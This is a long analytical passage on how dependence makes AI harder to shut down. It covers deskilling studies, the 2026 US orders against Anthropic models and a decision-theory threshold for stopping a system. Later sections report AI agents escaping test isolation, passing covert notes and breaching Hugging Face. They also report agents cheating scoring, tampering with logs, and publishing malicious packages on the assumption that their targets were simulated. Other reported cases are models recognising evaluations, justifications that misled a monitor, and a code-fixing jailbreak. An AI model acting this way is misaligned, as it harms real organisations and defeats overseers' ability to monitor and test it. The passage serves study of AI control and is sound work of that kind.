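The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021, with the AI on some days and off on others. They compared 795 procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19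 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see other patients. They did almost twice as many procedures in the second period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. Osmani also says that three months is a very short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the published objections, adds that the number of advanced growths found per procedure did not significantly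 decline.

The study also found that when the AI was on, the centres detected adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than doctors had achieved before it was introduced. That difference could be chance. But if AI helps doctors find more adenomas, as most trials suggest, something other than lost skill, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered both this rate and the later rate without AI.

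A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
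|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The AI did help the less experienced doctors, but they were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

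Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a shutdown would hurt most in its first days.

A third study followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. The doctors might have improved faster if AI had never been introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

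Randomised experiments give clearer results, but over a much shorter timescale. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes of working with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic that quickly, so the AI probably changed how much effort they were willing to make. This effect could make the first hour of a shutdown worse than its planners expect, but such short experiments are weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

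Skills that people never acquire may be a bigger problem than skills they lose. An experienced doctor who gets rusty can practise, whereas someone who has only ever worked with AI would have to learn the job from the beginning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who were given AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library than those who worked without it. According to the paper, this does not establish a lasting loss. The colonoscopy studies cannot show whether AI keeps doctors from acquiring skills in the first place, because every Norwegian doctor in the trial had already done at least 100 procedures.

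People may also refuse to work without AI even when they can. Besides the programmers who held tasks back from METR's experiment, others declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

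METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out of its study because developers didn't want to work without AI, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* makes this sound universal. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which would have deterred some people regardless of the rules on AI use. In its earlier study, from the first half of 2025, AI had made experienced programmers about 19% slower, so people can apparently become attached to a tool before it helps them much. That attachment alone is an obstacle for anyone who has to order a shutdown, because staff who expect to suffer will argue for an exception.

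The evidence that AI erodes existing skills is therefore weak so far. Ordinary staffing decisions are a stronger reason to expect AI to become harder to give up, since an employer that stops hiring and training people for a task will eventually have nobody who can do it.

### Whether AI is easier to leave than older software

Horizon may be a poor guide to AI. A business that uses a language model often sends it instructions in plain English, and several suppliers accept requests in the same or nearly the same format, so a programmer can sometimes switch models by changing a line of settings. Testing takes longer, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. A hospital, for example, would have to check a new model on its own cases before relying on it for dosages. Even so, M is likely to be far lower for a language model than for a system like Horizon.

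AI could also make old systems easier to leave. Horizon is hard to replace largely because few people understand its code. An AI agent can read old code, explain what it does, rewrite it in a modern language and write tests to check that the new version behaves like the old one. The Post Office began its failed replacement before agents could do this well. They might have prevented some of the delays, though the Post Office would still have had to move its data and retrain its branch staff.

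Most of this reduces only the switching cost. If the insurer can change models in an afternoon, it has a strong bargaining position with any one developer, but it still needs 300 claims handlers if all the models stop. Keeping a copy of a model with public weights protects it from a supplier's failure or a contract dispute, but would not help if it had to stop because of a danger common to all such models.

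Being able to switch easily between AI suppliers may even make it harder for a company to give up AI altogether. A company that can always turn to another supplier has less reason to keep its old software or the staff who could do the work by hand. Competition between suppliers also lowers prices, which makes it worthwhile to hand over more tasks. Each company would be acting sensibly, because the failure of a single supplier is the risk it is most likely to face.

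AI does reduce the exit cost when people use it to build something that runs without it. The insurer could have an AI agent write an ordinary program that settles simple claims by fixed rules. If every model stopped the next day, the program would still pay for broken windscreens. This works less well for claims that depend on a long letter or a disputed account of an accident, which is why the insurer bought the AI. If only AI could update the program, it would slowly go out of date during a long shutdown, but the insurer would have months to find programmers instead of only hours to respond.

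A company can do this only while it still has AI to write the program and people who know the work well enough to check it. It also has to want a fallback that uses no AI, which ordinary business doesn't require. Even if a rule requires the company to have an exit plan, the plan may only be to switch to another AI supplier.

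## Two attempts in 2026 to stop using a frontier model

In 2026 the US government twice ordered people to stop using AI models made by Anthropic. In February it told federal agencies to stop using Claude, the company's family of models, which the military had used since 2024. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours, while the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. The longer delay fits the idea that dependence makes an off switch harder to use, but the two orders differed in other ways that could also explain it.

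### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

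At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. It did so within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

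Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so an order aimed at some users became a worldwide shutdown. If it had been able to, Americans would have kept their access and the cost of stopping, C, would have been lower.

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

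Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening, so no court ruled on its legal basis. An order with uncertain legal backing can evidently still work if the company complies.

### The evidence about the jailbreak

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The public heard the government's account mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

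The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns with the White House.

Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

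After studying Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case. But every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

Anthropic also showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who said she was not being paid for her opinion. According to her account in The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when told to fix the code. Moussouris considered this "the model working as intended", since defenders need it to repair code.

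Most of the detailed evidence thus comes from Anthropic or through it, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger. The government published nothing that outsiders could use to check either version. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained about this in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He argued that Sacks and Anthropic could not both be right.

That seems correct about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem, but they may have been judging the same facts differently on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic later pointed out that the industry has no agreed way to grade how severe a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

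Officials also had reason to doubt that the stop would achieve much, since switching off one company's model could at best slow attackers down. Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and an earlier version of Mythos did so in three. In the week of the order, the Chinese company Moonshot released a capable coding model under a permissive licence, and another, Z.ai, published the weights of its own model days later. Krikorian concedes that none of this proves other models had caught up with Mythos.

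The Commerce Department acted anyway in June, although the evidence was disputed and the remedy was partial. The officials who gave the order went ahead despite doubts that are supposed to make such a power unusable, probably because they expected little of the disruption to affect them.

### What the shutdown cost users

In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner judged the immediate impact to be limited because few organisations had built anything on Fable 5 in three days. All of Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals stayed available. A fallback was already connected, because Fable 5 had been designed to pass the requests it blocked to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

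Gartner still advised companies not to accept this replacement automatically, and to pause any work that could not tolerate worse answers or different safety behaviour. It warned that where a company had chosen Fable 5 because weaker models were inadequate, the work might have to go back to people.

The organisations using Mythos had more to lose. About 200, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, had access at the start of June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Just Security reports that allied governments were also using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. More than 80 security specialists called the shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders without removing the risk.

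Krikorian made the same argument, and had seen the benefits himself. Mozilla had used the earlier version of Mythos to find 271 bugs that it fixed in a single release of Firefox. But his own figures suggest that a short interruption did limited harm. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 97 of them. With nearly 1,500 still unpatched, maintainers would have had plenty to fix during a few weeks without new discoveries.

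None of these accounts gives a total cost. Anthropic bore part of it, at an awkward time, because it had just filed confidentially to go public. But for most users, the shutdown meant going back to a model they had used the week before.

### Two ways to read the reversal

The government let Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day.

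Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

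One can read this episode as a successful use of leverage. The government stopped a model it considered dangerous, obtained changes and then let it run again. Wingrove and Metz report that officials had told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their concerns. The order also influenced OpenAI, which limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the administration's request.

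It can also be read as a government giving way to pressure to restore a service. Three days into the shutdown, Rozenshtein noted that both sides wanted it to end quickly, in the government's case because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Politicians abroad were already losing confidence. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

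The remedy also looks small compared with the alleged danger. If Fable 5 really had given the public a cyber weapon, a filter against one technique would be a weak reason to restore everyone's access.

The order in which the models returned supports the first reading. Officials allowed Mythos 5 back first, only for vetted defenders, and kept Fable 5, the public version, off until Anthropic had a fix. If commercial pressure had been decisive, they would more likely have started with Fable 5, which had far more users. Pressure may still explain why they accepted a narrow fix so soon. Because those 18 days did most users little harm, they don't show whether officials could have kept the models off if the shutdown had caused serious damage.

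### The Pentagon's attempt to give up Claude

The earlier order grew out of a disagreement over a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. An official involved already expected that leaving would be difficult, saying in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (15 February 2026) that any break would require "an orderly replacement".

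On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security. He also barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

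The order came just before a war with Iran. Within hours, the US military was using Claude to help select targets there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to sort through intelligence. The Washington Post's sources said the system suggested strike coordinates and ranked targets by importance. Scientific American points out that Claude summarised information for the military but could not fire weapons.

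The military was probably not disobeying orders. Trump had told agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but had also announced a six-month phase-out, and the military followed the slower instruction. With a war about to begin, it had no comparable model to switch to. Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to provide its Grok model for classified systems, but sources quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) doubted that it could fully replace Claude. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems.

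In a memo dated 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said commanders would have to remove Anthropic's AI from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, CBS News reports. On 17 March, another senior official, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to a different model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

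Much of the delay came from steps that had little to do with how good the models were. Engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified data. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months", one person told Scientific American.

Some users did not want to stop using Claude. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some were delaying the change and others were preparing to return to Claude, because they expected the two sides to settle. An IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. The contractor also said that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order because they had only just made the military's operators comfortable with AI.

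Several defence technology companies dropped Claude soon after the order, McNamee reports. In March, the Marine Corps announced that it would not use Claude in its version of Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. These organisations may have moved faster than others because they had less to undo.

### What happened when the six months ended

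The Pentagon had planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August, but missed that deadline by about five weeks. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's statement that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

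On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre republished the story as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Seven months is too long for an emergency but fast for a large organisation replacing software. The British Post Office was still using Horizon more than six years after the High Court found it unreliable. The Pentagon's move supports the view that language models are easier to replace than older systems, even on classified networks in wartime.

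The alternatives to Claude improved while the Pentagon was leaving, which helped. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He was defending his department's decision, and in March users had told reporters the opposite. Both accounts could have been true at the time, since all these companies released new models between March and September.

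Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it. If Gemini and ChatGPT had already been running on classified systems in February, most of the security reviews would have been finished before the Pentagon needed a fallback, and it would not have had to arrange one in a hurry.

### The supply-chain-risk litigation

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in its favour. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic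 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down the measures before her. She called the government's record justifying them "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But it could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms by telling other agencies and contractors to cut their ties.

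Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, disagreed with the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation it was reviewing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the court that Hegseth had acted within his authority under both the supply-chain law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

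These rulings hardly affected the Pentagon's formal leverage over Claude, since any customer may stop using a product. Their main effect on the phase-out was probably indirect. As long as Anthropic might win or settle, a user who liked Claude had a reason to put off replacing it.

Thayer's objection does point to another way dependence can weaken control. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic could restrict or withdraw a tool that soldiers relied on. In early June, the administration issued a memorandum requiring the national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. A military has good reasons to want this, but a developer's ability to withdraw its model is also one way to stop a dangerous system. An organisation that depends on AI may therefore try to remove other people's off switches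 and also hesitate to use its own.

Just Security notes that a week after that memorandum, the government made Anthropic do to allied governments what no company was supposed to be able to do to the United States.

### What the two cases can show

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude in the US military |
|---|---|---|
| Use before the order | Three days | Since 2024 |
| Fallbacks | Older Claude models and rivals' models, available at once | No equal on classified systems at first; rivals' models after months of work |
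| Who bore the cost | Anthropic, its customers worldwide and people defending software | The Pentagon itself, its contractors and Anthropic |
| Evidence of danger | A disputed report of one jailbreak | A dispute over contract terms, with a record one judge called slim |
| Time taken to stop | Hours | About seven months |
| Outcome | Controls lifted after 18 days | Pentagon moved to other models |

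Dependence can explain why one stop took hours and the other took months. Fable 5's users had barely started relying on it and could return to older models, and the Commerce Department did not have to run anything without it. Hegseth's order applied to his own department, which was using Claude to fight a war. The strength of the evidence cannot easily explain the difference, since people disputed the evidence in both cases.

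But the government also made different demands in the two cases. It presented the jailbreak as an urgent danger and demanded an immediate stop. For Claude, it announced a six-month phase-out, so the Pentagon's pace doesn't show how fast it could have moved in an emergency. The engineering also differed, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from its own service, while the Pentagon had to remove Claude from many systems that other companies had built. Two cases are too few to separate these causes.

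The phase-out is also hard to interpret because the Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk to all its systems and then kept using it in combat. If officials believed Claude was that risky, they must have thought that stopping at once would be even worse, which is how a high C is supposed to weaken leverage. If they didn't believe it and meant the label mainly as a punishment, they had no urgent reason to stop. The slim record that Judge Lin described makes the second explanation more likely. In that case, the phase-out is good evidence of how long it takes to replace a model, but weak evidence of what the military would do if it thought the model was dangerous.

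The government issued one order because it feared that people would misuse Fable 5, and the other because it objected to Anthropic's conditions on Claude. Neither order concerned a misaligned AI, and no model tried to avoid being switched off. Nobody had to give up AI altogether, so both cases tested the cost of changing models but not the exit cost.

The Fable 5 shutdown nonetheless counts against the strongest version of the worry, that governments would never dare to shut down a frontier model. Officials were willing to switch off a leading company's best model worldwide, on a Friday evening, with doubtful evidence and a novel use of the law.

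No one has yet tested a sudden order to stop a model that hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses have used for years. Lutnick has the right to reimpose the controls, and using it could eventually provide such a test. His department's first order interrupted three days of use, but a second would affect customers who had been building on the model since July.

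## How strong the evidence must be before stopping is worth the cost

The officials who had Fable 5 shut down acted on a disputed report, and most users lost little from the shutdown. If hospitals had depended on the model, the same report would have been a much weaker reason to stop it. The higher the cost of stopping, C, the stronger the evidence has to be, and a simple rule from decision theory gives the required strength.

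### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, and L the loss if a dangerous system keeps running. A stop may come too late or miss some copies, so let q be the chance that it prevents the loss. If people let the system run, their expected loss is p·L. If they stop it, they pay C whether or not it was dangerous, and they still lose L if it was dangerous and the stop fails. Stopping is the better choice when:

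C + p(1 − q)L < pL, which simplifies to p·q·L > C

The two choices are equally bad at the threshold probability, p*:

p* = C/(qL)

Suppose L = 100 and q = 0.8, in a unit that measures both kinds of loss. Briefly stopping a system that few people use might cause a loss of 0.04. The stop is then justified if the chance of danger is at least 0.04/80, which is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If people have come to depend on the system and C is 20, the threshold rises to 25%. The danger and the switch are the same, but the second stop requires a probability 500 times as high.

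The threshold also rises when it is doubtful that a stop would work. If rivals' models would do most of the same damage anyway, q might be only 0.2. With C = 20, p* would then be 100%, so stopping would be no better than carrying on even if everyone knew the system was dangerous.

The hospital director who waited all weekend faced a one in twenty chance that the AI was altering dosage records, and she expected a shutdown to cause three deaths. By this rule, she should have shut the AI down only if doing so would have saved more than 60 lives (3/0.05) had it really been altering the records. If the old software had still been running as a fallback, a shutdown would have caused almost no deaths, and saving one or two lives would have been reason enough.

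The rule weighs only average losses. Someone who would pay extra to avoid a disaster should stop at a lower probability.

### How much a warning should change people's minds

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the system were dangerous than if it were safe. Multiplying the odds of danger before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

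Suppose people start with a 1% probability that a system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 99. A monitor then raises an alarm that is five times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds become 5 to 99, or a probability of about 5%. If stopping loses so little that the threshold is 0.05%, it was already worthwhile before the alarm. But the alarm is not enough to reach a threshold of 25%. That would take evidence 33 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe.

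Several weaker warnings can combine into a strong one. Three alarms, each with a ratio of five, multiply to 125, which would raise a 1% probability to about 56%. This works only if the alarms are independent. Three alerts caused by the same badly configured test may provide little more evidence than one.

A ratio of 33 is hard to reach with evidence about AI behaviour, because much of what looks alarming has an innocent explanation that would produce it almost as often. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 had this problem.

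### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left one another notes in an internal store of software packages, used flaws in that store to reach the internet, and searched Hugging Face for answers. There they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

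OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scans to the hacking test, saw that agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. The scans were weak evidence, since a hacking test is meant to produce hacking, but the message board was stronger evidence because nobody had asked the agents to communicate. The leaders who handled the next alert, on 5 July, did not recognize its significance. They took the store offline, made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

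The break-in looked like an ordinary crime. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered the link only on 20 July, when it found that its agents had been holding Hugging Face credentials.

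People drew different conclusions from the same events. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but its technical report, released the same day, also describes "an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation found that within four hours agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. The sponsor of a bill in Congress on AI shutdowns cited the breach and warned that AI systems can "go rogue" (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises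 alarms*, 2026).

Some agents took part in the hacking, while others refused, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". The same model could therefore behave well or badly depending on its task and what other agents told it, which makes it hard to give a single probability that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI shut down the model that had done most of the damage, an internal research model, and locked away its weights. No customers used that model, so the loss was mainly some research. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, but OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 on sale, arguing that the public version runs with safeguards that were missing from the test. It later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. This is a good reason to think the public version was less dangerous, although the evidence comes from the company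 that would have lost money by withdrawing it. Under the threshold rule, OpenAI would have made the same two decisions even if the models had been equally dangerous, because withdrawing GPT-5.6 would have cost far more.

### Anthropic's three readings of its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests built by an outside company. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

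In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

At first, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the models' behaviour as well as the faulty setup. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.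 The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic changed its mind after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited what it saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its targets were fake, stronger signs that they were real should have made it stop more often. These signs made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. That result is much more likely if the model was reckless than if it was honestly mistaken.

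Some of the reassuring evidence also turned out to be weak. In July, Anthropic had stressed that its newest model, an internal one, stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran that moment, the model usually kept attacking, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck.

Anthropic's researchers had full records and access to the models, but they took about six weeks to get from the first reading to the third and still sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Someone deciding whether to shut down a hospital's AI would probably have only hours and much less information.

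The strength of the evidence evidently doesn't determine by itself whether people stop a model. In June, the government forced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which use the same underlying model, offline over a disputed jailbreak. On 31 August, Mythos 5 was available to selected partners and Fable 5 to customers, even though Mythos 5 had attacked real companies. Anthropic had paused its hacking tests and some training. It found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the partners use Mythos 5 without those filters.

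### When a model may know it is being tested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm but treats the incident as serious.

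In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

A model's behavior in a test, good or bad, is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. It may have behaved badly only because it thought nobody could get hurt, or well only because it thought somebody was watching. The second problem is becoming hard to avoid. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

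Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to about 0.2%. But if the dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes about 97% of the time. A pass then provides almost no evidence of safety, and the probability of danger stays at about 1%. This is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

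Newer models behave better in Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they notice when they are being tested. Anthropic favours the training explanation. In its simulations, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the situation was fake. This supports Anthropic's view if the models write down everything they suspect.

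Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes reality for a test can do as much damage as one that intends harm. Bad behaviour in a faulty test should be treated similarly. AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The faulty task partly excuses the model, but the behaviour still matters because people also give AI impossible tasks in ordinary work.

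A model's justifications can mislead automated monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its incident and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it could stop a test with little harm to anyone outside the organization.

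### Waiting for better evidence

If the evidence is weak, it can make sense to wait for more. Take C = 20 again, but suppose p has reached 30%, just above the threshold of 25%. A week of testing would show for certain whether the system is dangerous, and people would then stop it only if it was. If nothing else changes during the week, waiting cuts the expected loss by more than half:

| Choice | Expected loss |
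|---|---|
| Let the system run without testing it | 30 |
| Stop now | 26 |
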